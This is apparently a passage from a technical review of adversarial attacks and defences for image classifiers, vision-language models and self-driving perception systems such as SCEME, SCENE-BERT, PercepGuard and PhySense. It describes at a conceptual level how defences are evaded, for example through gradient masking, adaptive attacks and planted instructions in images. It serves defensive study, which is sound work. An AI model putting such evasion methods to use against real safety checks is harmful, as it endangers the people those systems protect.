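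Joel Dapello and others have trained networks to reproduce activity recorded in monkeys' visual cortex. However, Guo and colleagues attacked monkey neurons with adversarial images and found them no more robust than units in adversarially trained networks. A network that copied the neurons perfectly might therefore be no more robust than an adversarially trained one, at least at the level of single units.

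Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, trained networks to match people's judgements about which parts of an image matter. They used maps from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the regions that help them recognise an object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty when the network's gradient, which shows the pixels that most affect its answer, differs from the human map. Nearly 200,000 of the training images had such maps.

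The researchers measured robustness as the average size, in the L2 norm, of the smallest successful perturbation they could find. The average was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network was easier to attack but 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Successful attacks on harmonized networks also fell more on features that people use. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture almost untouched.

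The attacks follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the harmonizer trains to concentrate where people look. Testing where the attacks land therefore measures something close to what the training optimised. The attack took only three steps at each budget tried, so a longer one might find smaller perturbations. Because Linsley and colleagues reported an average distance instead of accuracy at a fixed budget, their results can't be added to the table above.

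They argue that an attack on the features people use is less dangerous because people will notice it or be affected in the same way. That would make attacks easier to detect if a person checks the images, but it would not help a driverless car, which still has to identify road signs correctly. Gaziv and colleagues also showed that some perturbations can make people choose the wrong category.

### The best adversarially trained networks

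The most common public ranking of robust networks is RobustBench, which relies mainly on AutoAttack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In slides for a 2023 conference, Sitawarin and colleagues gave the record as 70.69%, for a network trained with 50 million artificially generated images, compared with 64.25% for an earlier network trained with a million. They took this as a sign of diminishing returns and a reason to try part labels instead. Progress has been slow since then. Of the networks mentioned earlier, Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 73.71% and the best in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%.

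These scores look much higher than those of the part-based networks, but they are not comparable because CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and tiny images. On ImageNet, Li, Liu and colleagues claim a record only for ResNet-50, a fairly small network by current standards. They tested ten photographs from each of the 1,000 categories instead of the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses, because that set had none from three categories. Their figures are therefore not exactly comparable with the official ranking.

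None of these results shows a human-like design outperforming the best adversarially trained networks. The part-based networks that did best at the usual perturbation sizes were also adversarially trained, so the part-based design supplemented that training rather than replacing it.

### Why measured robustness often disappears

Many defences have looked much stronger in their designers' tests than in later ones. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the direction an attacker should follow without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, a standard gradient-based attack fails, and the defence appears to work. But an attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there,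 change the pixels enough to cross a rounding boundary, and check whether the label changes.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that loosely imitates how the eye samples a scene. It gives the network several versions of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers. Combining layers could help because an attack on the final answer may leave the predictions of earlier layers correct. To prevent one extreme prediction from deciding the outcome, the combining rule borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

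The defence withstood several leading attacks. Its gradients also looked human-like, since a perturbation towards a given class tended to resemble that class. This seemed good evidence that the network had learned meaningful features and was not just masking its gradients.

Perturbations that look meaningful to people turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, which also matters for the harmonized networks. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used adaptive attacks at 8/255 to reduce the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The network adds noise to its inputs, so the gradient from a single run can be misleading, and the combining rule can also hide directions that would help an attacker. An attacker can deal with the noise by averaging gradients over many runs.

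The attackers also made a mistake in an early version of their code, which let perturbations exceed the budget, by as much as 20 times according to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. At that size, some perturbations would have changed pixels by 160 of their 255 steps. The 11% comes from the corrected code. The note describes the defence's remaining robustness as "non-trivial", which is consistent with 11%, since many undefended networks fall to zero. But 11% is far below the original 62%, and even further below the results of the best adversarially trained networks.

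Other defences have failed for different reasons. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* examines a defence that picks one of several networks at random for each image. The defence looked strong against an adaptive version of projected gradient descent, but under an attack designed for random ensembles it was less robust than a single adversarially trained network. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found a bug in the evaluation code of a defence accepted at a leading security conference. After he changed one line of the code, the defence's accuracy under attack fell to zero.

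A successful attack is easier to verify than a successful defence. Anyone can check that an altered image stays within the permitted amount of change and that the network gets it wrong, but an attack may fail only because the attacker made a mistake or gave up too early. Designers also have less reason to look for errors when their defence does well.

After training, the PartImageNet++ classifier is an ordinary network with usable gradients, the kind AutoAttack was designed for. A weak attack is therefore a less likely explanation for the small gain on ImageNet than for the larger one reported for ROCK. Someone outside the team still needs to attack ROCK's touching test, preferably by replacing the yes-or-no answer with a smooth measure of how close two parts are to touching.

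## Can a system detect an attack by checking whether the objects in a scene fit together?

Suppose an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a picture, reports five cars, a lorry and a boat on a motorway. Boats rarely appear among moving cars, so the label "boat" is doubtful even if the network gives it 99% confidence. A context-consistency check learns from ordinary pictures which objects usually appear together, and raises an alarm when a label does not fit the rest of the scene.

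*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) based its check on people's ability to recognise objects that are out of place. But a person who sees a boat on a motorway usually still recognises it as a boat, whereas the check treats the odd surroundings as evidence that the label is wrong.

Researchers test these checks against three kinds of attack. A misclassification attack makes the network mislabel an object, a hiding attack makes it miss an object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

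### Learning the usual context of each class

Li, Zhu and colleagues attached their check, SCEME, to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, often several overlapping ones for the same object, and the second stage labels each region.

SCEME links every region to every other region and to an extra node that represents the whole scene. Each region starts with a list of numbers that describe its appearance. SCEME then updates these numbers using messages from the other regions and the scene. In simplified form, the update is

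new = u × old + (1 − u) × proposal.

The proposal combines the old numbers with the incoming message. The value u is a learned "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old description is kept, and a second gate sets how much the old numbers contribute to the proposal. The gate values therefore record how the surroundings changed the region's description. Together with the appearance numbers, they form the region's context profile.

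For each class, the researchers then trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. An auto-encoder trained on boat profiles reconstructs those well and other profiles badly. When Faster R-CNN labels a car on the motorway "boat", SCEME passes the region's profile to the boat auto-encoder. The profile looks like that of a car among cars, so the reconstruction error is large. SCEME flags an attack if the error exceeds a set threshold.

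The tests used two collections of photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories and an average of 2.3 objects per picture, while COCO has 80 categories and an average of 7.7. The researchers tried all three kinds of attack, both as digital perturbations and as stickers added to the pictures by computer. SCEME's AUC ranged from 0.869 to 0.989.

Much of this success did not depend on relations between objects. A version that used only the appearance numbers scored between 0.810 and 0.976, and the full profile added at most 0.076. The appearance numbers contain some context, because units in the later layers of Faster R-CNN respond to the whole picture. But a separate check based only on which objects appear together scored much lower, between 0.546 and 0.810. SCEME also did better when more regions covered the attacked object, which suggests that it partly detects disagreement between overlapping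 views of the same object.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. In a separate test with 1,000 attacked stop signs from COCO, SCEME caught 54% when the researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of clean regions, and 89% when they allowed 5%. Suppose one region in 10,000 is under attack, so that a million regions include 100 attacked ones. At the stricter setting, SCEME would catch 54 of them but also flag about 1,000 clean regions, so only about one alarm in 20 would be genuine.

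The stop-sign test also differs from the example that motivated it, in which a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. COCO has no category for speed-limit signs, so the wrong labels must have been for other objects, many of which would look more out of place at a junction than a speed-limit sign.

### Reading a scene as a sentence

SCEME depends on the internal workings of Faster R-CNN. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check designed to work with almost any object detector, using only the detector's final list of labels and positions.

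The method divides the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each object into a "word" that combines its label with the grid cell containing its centre. A car in the middle of the picture might become "car-5". With COCO's 80 categories, this gives 80 × 9 = 720 possible words. The words for one picture, in order of position, form a sentence.

The researchers trained a version of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, on sentences made from the correct labels of ordinary photographs. To check a new picture, their system, SCENE-BERT, hides each object's label in turn and predicts it from the others. It then records the model's confidence in the label that the object detector reported. The picture's score is the lowest of these confidence values.

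In the motorway scene, to use invented numbers, the model might give the reported cars 0.5 or more, the lorry 0.2 and the boat 0.001. The picture's score would be the lowest of these, 0.001, which would trigger an alarm.

Taking the lowest value makes false alarms more likely in crowded scenes. Suppose each correctly labelled object has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others. A picture with two objects then causes a false alarm about 2% of the time, and one with eight objects about 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸).

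For most tests, Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 digital attacks with a budget of 10 steps out of 255. They compared SCENE-BERT with SCEME and with feature squeezing, which ignores context. Feature squeezing smooths the picture and reduces its range of colours, then measures how much the network's output changes. The table gives the AUC per picture, with Faster R-CNN as the object detector.

| Check | Photographs | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
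|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | PASCAL VOC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| SCENE-BERT | PASCAL VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Feature squeezing | PASCAL VOC | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SCENE-BERT | COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Feature squeezing | COCO | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT did well when a wrong label appeared in the list. In one picture, the attack changed a peacock's label to "boat", and in another it changed a horse's label to "dining table". SCENE-BERT caught both attacks. SCEME missed them, perhaps because it also weighs how an object looks.

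On COCO, however, SCENE-BERT detected attacks that hide objects barely better than chance, because a street with eight objects usually still makes sense with seven. This is a serious weakness for a self-driving car, since missing a pedestrian is more dangerous than mislabelling one.

### Which relations the checks use

Both checks rely heavily on co-occurrence, which corresponds to "probability", one of the five relations that Biederman and colleagues tested in people. SCENE-BERT also uses each object's rough position, recorded as a grid cell, and it did worse against all three kinds of attack on PASCAL VOC without this information. But the cell only records where an object is in the picture. If a boat and a car are in the same cell, SCENE-BERT cannot distinguish a boat behind the car from a boat on its roof.

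SCENE-BERT does not include size, although a wrong size impaired people's detection of objects more than any other violation. SCEME can learn from relative size and location, because these influence how much each region attends to the others. Neither check explicitly represents whether an object rests on something or whether one solid object hides another.

Yin and colleagues deliberately left out interactions, such as a man riding a horse. A system has to recognise an interaction before it can judge whether it makes sense, and they considered existing methods for recognising interactions too inaccurate even on clean pictures. A more detailed check could therefore raise more false alarms, because the system could misrecognise each additional relation.

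### Lone objects, real oddities and plausible mistakes

A check on relations between objects cannot work if the picture contains only one object. Yin and colleagues excluded such pictures from their experiments. SCEME can also use the object's appearance, the background and any overlapping regions, so it might still detect an attack on a single stop sign on an empty road.

Some combinations of objects are rare but real, such as a boat being towed along a motorway. Suppose that a real boat appears in one of every 10,000 motorway pictures and that an attack produces a false one in one of every million. If the check flags every boat, about 99% of its boat alarms will concern real boats. Flagging fewer boats would let more attacks through. Neither team tested its check separately on clean but unusual scenes. Simulated rooms like those in *When Pigs Fly* would be suitable for such a test.

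A wrong label on one object can also lead a system to flag the objects near it. Li, Zhu and colleagues show a picture in which an attack on a horse led SCEME to flag a nearby person too. They found that this rarely happened, because the person's appearance and the rest of the context usually prevented it.

Attacks are harder to detect when they keep the scene plausible, and Yin and colleagues concede that their check cannot catch a bus labelled as a car. They argue that such mistakes do less harm because a driverless car is unlikely to hit a bus just because it labelled it a car. That is reasonable for a bus, but less so for a speed-limit sign labelled with the wrong limit, which fits the road equally well.

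In both studies, the attackers knew everything about the object detector but did not try to defeat the context check, so neither check was tested against an adaptive attack.

### Asking a vision-language model

A check trained on PASCAL VOC covers only 20 kinds of object, and trailers are not among them. Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures and text, so they might recognise that a towed boat is normal and a floating one is not. Mumuni and Mumuni similarly argue that conventional defences in general cannot reason about whether a prediction is illogical, and that large pretrained models contain a good deal of implicit knowledge about the world.

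The next two studies use vision-language models to detect attacks, but neither checks whether the objects in a scene fit together. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a picture contained an adversarial patch. Their system first divides the picture into a grid and compares each cell with a database of known patches. It then shows the model the most similar patches, along with pictures that contain them, and prompts it for a yes-or-no answer.

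One test used 400 ImageNet pictures, half of them with a patch, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 was right 53% to 63% of the time without examples, depending on the size of the patch and the network under attack, and 91% to 99% of the time with four examples. Comparing the cells with the database, without a vision-language model, gave the right answer 55% to 64% of the time.

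So Gemini detected patches very well with examples but poorly without them. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which detected the largest patches about 90% of the time without examples, though it did little better than chance on the smallest. With or without examples, the models had to recognise what a patch looks like, which does not require understanding the scene. The method also needs a representative database, as Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge. Their database included patches made by one of the two methods used in the tests, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the system would detect entirely new kinds of patch.

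Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, look for a subtler inconsistency using models like CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. An attack may raise the score for one wrong label but not change the scores for related descriptions the way a real object would. Their detector therefore measures how well a picture matches many general descriptions in seven categories.

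One of its measurements links descriptions with similar meanings and adds up the squared differences between their scores:

E = Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)².

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the picture's scores for two linked descriptions, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Suppose a picture of a real boat scores 0.30 for "boat" and 0.29 for "ship". With a link of strength 1, the pair adds 0.0001 to E. If an attack makes a picture of a car score 0.30 for "boat" but only 0.20 for "ship", the pair adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A small classifier combines E with other measurements, such as how much the scores change when the picture changes slightly.

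The researchers report that the detector distinguished attacked from clean pictures well and remained useful against kinds of attack it had not seen in training. They also tested attacks designed with the detector in mind, and describe their method as a complement to other defences. The detector checks whether the descriptions of a picture agree with one another. But it could rarely check how separate objects are arranged, because the three collections of pictures used, including CIFAR-10, mostly show a single object.

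### Do these models understand relations?

To judge from a description how objects are arranged, a model has to distinguish "a car towing a boat" from "a boat towing a car". The title of *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, names the basic problem. A bag-of-words model records which words a sentence contains but not their order. If it represents a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word, both towing descriptions get the same total, and any picture matches them equally well.

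This is the binding problem again, with the words of a sentence instead of the parts of an object. According to the title of a later study, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), the failure arises when CLIP compares a picture with a text, not when it processes either one alone. CLIP may therefore encode who does what but lose that information in the comparison. This is a problem for a scene check based on CLIP's matching scores, which come from that comparison.

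Models that answer questions in words do more than compute one matching score, so they may not share this weakness, but they have others. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that vision-language models often struggle to base their answers on the picture. Long written reasoning can make this worse by drawing the model's attention from the image to the text. A model might then reject a real boat on a motorway because the words "boat" and "motorway" rarely appear together.

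Models also report objects that are not there, even in unaltered pictures. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, check how well each reported object matches the picture across several wordings of the question, and whether a particular region of the picture supports it. They combine the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5, so a high score on one check cannot easily make up for a low score on the other.

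With this check, the share of descriptions from the model LLaVA-1.5-7B that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. A scene check that relied on such a model would therefore still sometimes compare the label with objects that are not in the image.

### Attacks on the checker

An attacker may not need to make a scene plausible if the altered picture also misleads the model that checks it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a large share of the attacks it covers were tested on models that combine pictures and text. It also finds that studies measure robustness in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

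The weakness can be extreme. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three LLaVA models with different amounts of adversarial training. On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, the model with none scored 0% under an attack with a budget of 4/255. A model with a more robust image encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers, scored 23%, and one with extensive adversarial training scored 61%.

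Looking more closely at part of a picture does not necessarily help a model resist attacks. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which the model first selects the region most relevant to a question, then answers using both that region and the whole picture. They tested two small models on eight kinds of ordinary distortion, such as blur, and four kinds of attack. On average, accuracy fell by 26.3% of its original value with the extra step and by 18.6% without it. For the four attacks alone, it fell by about 43% and 38%, a smaller difference.

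Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the region selected for the second look. If a perturbation makes the model look in the wrong place, the second look adds misleading evidence. The method still gave more correct answers than the ordinary one in 79 of 96 comparisons on altered pictures, because it started from a higher accuracy. But in one test with projected gradient descent, LLaVA's accuracy fell to 19% with both methods.

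### More time to reason

Since 2024, some models have worked through a problem in writing before they answer, and they can reason for longer when given more computing time. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that longer reasoning often made such models harder to attack on text tasks. When a task had clear rules, such as doing a sum while ignoring a planted instruction, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous.

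A version of OpenAI's o1 model that accepts images had to label photographs whose pixel values had been changed by up to 16 steps out of 255. The changes came from other researchers, who had optimised them to fool Google's Bard. The model's accuracy rose consistently with reasoning time. But according to the figures that McDonald and colleagues give, the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning time shown.

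Even that gain may be only partly due to resistance to attack. An attack counted as successful whenever the model chose a wrong label, even if it would have made the same mistake on the clean photograph, and accuracy on clean photographs also rose with reasoning time. The perturbations were also designed for a different model, so an attack aimed at o1 itself might have done more damage. Zaremba and colleagues leave stronger attacks on images for future research.

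More reasoning does not always help with text either. In the OpenAI experiments, attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long on a particular problem, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also helped smaller open models, but made them less robust if attackers had access to the intermediate steps.

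To explain the weak results with images, McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already make reasonable sense of the attacked picture, which depends on its training. In one experiment, they told models to ignore text planted in a picture, while an attack tried to make the models repeat it. The instruction made the attack much harder against the LLaVA model with extensive adversarial training. It made almost no difference to the moderately robust model, and the attack still succeeded against the model without adversarial training.

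They then tested a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, on the same perturbed photographs OpenAI had used. Longer reasoning added little robustness at first, but it helped considerably more after they adversarially trained the model's image encoder. Adversarial training at large scale can make models much more robust. Zaremba and colleagues cite an image classifier, adversarially trained on about five billion examples, that kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

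One of the photographs shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. There are 28 mentions of the snout in the retrained InternVL's reasoning and four in the original model's. The original model checked for the right attribute but failed to detect it in the attacked picture, so it concluded that the insect had no snout and gave the wrong answer.

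## How does a defence based on attributes, behaviour and interactions work for a self-driving car?

A photograph of a boat on a motorway may not show whether the boat is on a trailer. A few seconds of video usually will, because a towed boat keeps pace with the car in front of it. Self-driving cars record video constantly, so a defence can compare an object's label with how the object moves.

In a self-driving car, an object detector usually works with a tracker, which links the detections of one object from frame to frame. Together they give each object a label and a track, the series of rectangles that enclose it in successive frames. A patch on the back of a car may change the car's label to "pedestrian" while its track remains that of a car.

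### Does it move like a person?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks only motion. It records the position, height and width of the rectangle around the object in each frame, and a recurrent network uses this sequence to classify the object. Pedestrians, for example, have tall, narrow rectangles that often appear near the edge of the picture. If the network's class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

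The network needed about five frames to decide. Man and colleagues put this at 0.17 seconds, based on 30 frames per second, but their test videos ran at only five frames per second, so the five frames covered most of a second.

On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects and caught nearly every attack by someone who did not know about it. Man and colleagues then attacked the detector and PercepGuard together, using the gradients of both. With the largest patches, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 85.67%. PercepGuard uses only an object's motion relative to the camera, so a car that stays the same distance ahead can look much like a pedestrian seen from a stationary vehicle.

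The car's speed helps tell these cases apart, since a pedestrian can't stay ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. When the network also received the car's speed and the object's relative speed, it caught 99.35% of the adaptive attacks. But this test used videos from Carla, a driving simulator, so some of the improvement may come from the different videos. Detection fell to 85.26% when attackers could also falsify the speed sensor's readings, and to 72.74% when they could falsify both those and the readings from the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

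PercepGuard missed two of 45 attacks carried out on real vehicles with a monitor or a projector. In both, the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, which is a plausible walking speed. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports that, for cameras that follow a moving target, PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of the attacks adapted to evade such checks.

### Do the parts move with the object?

An attacker may also interfere with the track. In a tracker-hijacking attack, the rectangle drifts away from a real pedestrian, and the car's software treats the road as clear. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) designed *VOGUES* to detect this by looking for an object's parts, such as a person's head, torso and limbs or a vehicle's wheels, roof and bumpers.

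VOGUES finds the parts with pose estimation, which locates joints and other key points, and pairs each set of parts with a tracked object. It raises an alarm if either a rectangle or a set of parts has no match. A recurrent network also checks that the parts move plausibly relative to one another.

Muller and colleagues say that VOGUES models human perception, and it resembles part-based theories of recognition more closely than PercepGuard does. VOGUES detected 99.49% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones, with false alarms in 3.29% of cases overall. It cannot detect a realistic pedestrian that an attacker projects into the scene, because the projection has all the right parts. People may also mistake such a projection for a real person.

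Muller and colleagues report that an adaptive attack needs perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier work on trackers to evade VOGUES, and 49.9% stronger than those in a non-adaptive attack. The second figure is the better measure of how much difficulty the defence itself adds.

### Turning video into physical evidence

PhySense uses more kinds of evidence than either of these systems. It works out its own label for each object, compares this with the detector's label, and offers a correction if they disagree.

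First, a neural network converts the flat rectangle around each object into a three-dimensional box with eight corners. The average of the corners gives the object's position. Changes in position give its velocity, and three successive positions give its acceleration:

a = r² [c(t) − 2c(t − 1/r) + c(t − 2/r)].

Here r is the number of frames per second and c is the position along one axis. Suppose an object appears at 10.0, 11.0 and 12.2 metres in successive frames, at five frames per second. Its acceleration is then 25 × (12.2 − 22.0 + 10.0) = 5 metres per second squared. If the true middle position was 11.1 metres, the object was not accelerating, so a position error of 10 centimetres can look like hard acceleration. Yu and colleagues ignore vertical motion because on a road it is small compared with such errors.

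The box also gives the object's length, width and height. For each of these, PhySense uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of every class. It sorts the objects in its training data into size ranges, or bins, and the rule reduces to a count:

P(class | bin) = objects of that class in the bin / all objects in the bin.

Suppose the training data contained 420 objects between 4 and 5 metres long, 400 of them cars and 20 trucks. A new object of that length would then have about a 95% probability of being a car. This figure depends partly on how common cars were in the training data. PhySense also treats length, width and height as independent, although long vehicles tend to be wide and tall, so it partly counts the same evidence three times.

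For texture, PhySense uses local binary patterns. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, writing 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each darker one. Eight digits allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and PhySense counts how often each occurs in eight small regions placed at random on the object. A set of decision trees then turns the combined counts into class probabilities. If an adversarial patch covers a quarter of the object, only about two of the eight regions will fall on it.

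A recurrent network recognises an object's behaviour from its positions, speeds, accelerations and sizes, which it processes both forwards and backwards in time. Yu and colleagues trained it on 13,857 examples with labels such as "vehicle turning left". Fixed rules then remove impossible answers. If the network gives 50% to turning left, 30% to standing still and 20% to going straight, but the object is moving at 8 metres per second, the rules delete "standing still" and rescale the other two to 71% and 29%.

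Finally, PhySense looks for interactions between pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. One test predicts where two paths will cross and when each road user will reach that point. For example, a car 40 metres from the crossing point at 10 metres per second and a cyclist 20 metres away at 5 metres per second will both arrive in four seconds, so the system treats them as interacting. The system also links objects that are very close together. Further rules distinguish 25 types of interaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

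Yu and colleagues reason that a mislabelled object is still there and still affects others. The driver behind a patched car keeps a safe distance even when a vision system mislabels the car. PhySense therefore relies partly on that driver's ability to recognise it. This would help less if the vehicle behind were also self-driving and its vision system were fooled by the same patch.

### Choosing all the labels at once

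PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, like the one Parikh and colleagues used for the segments of a photograph, and chooses the set of labels with the highest total score:

E = Σₖ [Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + Σ_b p_b(k) w₁(yₖ)] + Σ₍ₖ,ⱼ₎ I(k, j) w₂(yₖ, yⱼ).

In this formula, yₖ is the label proposed for object k. The first term adds the probabilities of that label given each attribute f, such as length or texture. The second term uses p_b(k), the probability that the object shows behaviour b, and counts only behaviours that belong to the proposed label. In the last term, I(k, j) is 1 if objects k and j interact and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ so that the true labels score as high as possible compared with the labels the system would otherwise choose.

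Suppose car A has a patch on its back that makes the detector classify it as a pedestrian, and car B is following it. The table shows invented scores for two possible labels, with size reduced to a single number and w₁ set to 1.

| Evidence | A as car | A as pedestrian | B as car | B as pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Texture | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
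| Behaviour | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.60 | 2.65 | 0.35 |

On this evidence alone, A would be a pedestrian, because the patch has spoiled its texture. But the two objects interact. Let w₂ be 0.5 for two cars, 0.2 for a car and a pedestrian, and 0.1 for two pedestrians. The four possible totals are

- A car, B car: 1.40 + 2.65 + 0.5 = 4.55;
- A pedestrian, B car: 1.60 + 2.65 + 0.2 = 4.45;
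- A pedestrian, B pedestrian: 1.60 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 2.05;
- A car, B pedestrian: 1.40 + 0.35 + 0.2 = 1.95.

PhySense chooses the first, sees that the detector disagrees about A, raises an alarm and suggests "car".

Adding probabilities limits the effect of one corrupted attribute, whereas multiplying likelihood ratios does not. However strong the texture evidence is, it can add no more than 1 to any label's score, though that can still be enough to change the result. If the patch pushed A's texture scores to 0 for "car" and 1 for "pedestrian", the best total would be 4.65, for a pedestrian followed by a car. The limit also weakens accurate evidence. An object 15 metres long cannot be a pedestrian, yet its length lowers that label's score by at most 1.

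As published, the formula records only whether two objects interact. The 25 types of interaction can influence the score only indirectly, if at all.

To save time, PhySense reuses a label from earlier frames when its label and the detector's have matched. The whole process took 0.037 seconds per input on average, and most of that time was spent on texture. In a simulation, the delay shifted the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average along each axis.

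### Recordings, simulations and a Tesla

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on short videos, each following one bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car or truck. They took 21,763 from nuScenes and 5,212 from KITTI, two collections of real driving recordings, and made 26,854 with Carla. They then added simulated patches and projections that turned with the object. To measure how well PhySense detected attacks and corrected labels, they used only objects that the detector, YOLOv3, labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly under it.

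| Videos and patch size | Successful attacks | Detected | Corrected | False alarms | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, large | 15,810 | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% | 5.43% |
| nuScenes, small | 16,833 | 100% | 98.15% | 4.76% | 5.57% |
| KITTI, large | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.02% |
| KITTI, small | 4,263 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Carla, large | 13,089 | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% | 0.24% |
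| Carla, small | 13,252 | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.23% | 0.39% |

The five classes do not include traffic signs, although the paper's introduction uses a stop sign to illustrate the danger. Because a stop sign and a speed-limit sign can be about the same size and both stand still, PhySense would have to tell them apart by surface texture or by how traffic behaves around them. Its interaction rules cover only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, so these results do not show that it could protect a car from a doctored stop sign.

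For the road tests, Yu and colleagues recorded 8.6 hours of driving with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. They attacked a small car and an SUV with printed patches, screens and projected patterns. PhySense's corrections were slightly less accurate than on the datasets, because passing vehicles and pedestrians sometimes hid the target. Screens and projectors often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested them mainly in garages and on roads in the evening. They ran PhySense on recordings copied from the car, so the tests did not measure how well Tesla's own software resists attack.

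To find out which evidence mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time and retrained the system.

| Version | Objects corrected | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.3% | – |
| Without interactions | 88.6% | 9.7 |
| Without texture | 87.0% | 11.3 |
| Without behaviour | 83.3% | 15.0 |
| Without size | 70.2% | 28.1 |

Relations between objects contributed least by this measure, though removing them still raised the share of uncorrected objects from 1.7% to 11.4%. The four kinds of evidence overlap, so these results do not fully separate their contributions. For example, the behaviour network also receives the object's size, so removing the separate size scores may not remove all information about size.

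### Do the reported rates fit together?

Yu and colleagues define misses, or false negatives, as objects that both the detector and PhySense labelled wrongly. On nuScenes with large patches, they report a miss rate of 5.43%. If a miss means that PhySense raised no alarm, the rate should be 100% − 99.65% = 0.35%. If it means that PhySense failed to give the true label, the rate should be 100% − 98.34% = 1.66%. Neither rate matches the reported 5.43%. With small patches, the same two definitions give 0% and 1.85%, but the reported rate is 5.57%.

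The researchers may have calculated the miss rate differently, for instance by averaging over classes so that a rare class with many errors counted as much as a common one. The KITTI results also suggest an unstated method of averaging or counting. One uncorrected object out of 3,737 would give a correction rate of 99.97%, so a rate of 99.99% cannot come from simply counting objects. It may come from counting frames. The difference matters on the road because a system can be right in most frames and still mislabel an object at the moment the car has to brake.

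### Five hundred false alarms

With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare. If a car meets 10,000 objects and attackers have altered 10 of them, PhySense would raise about 500 false alarms even if it detected all 10. About one alarm in 51 would be genuine. If the car accepted every correction, it would replace about 500 correct labels with wrong ones to repair 10.

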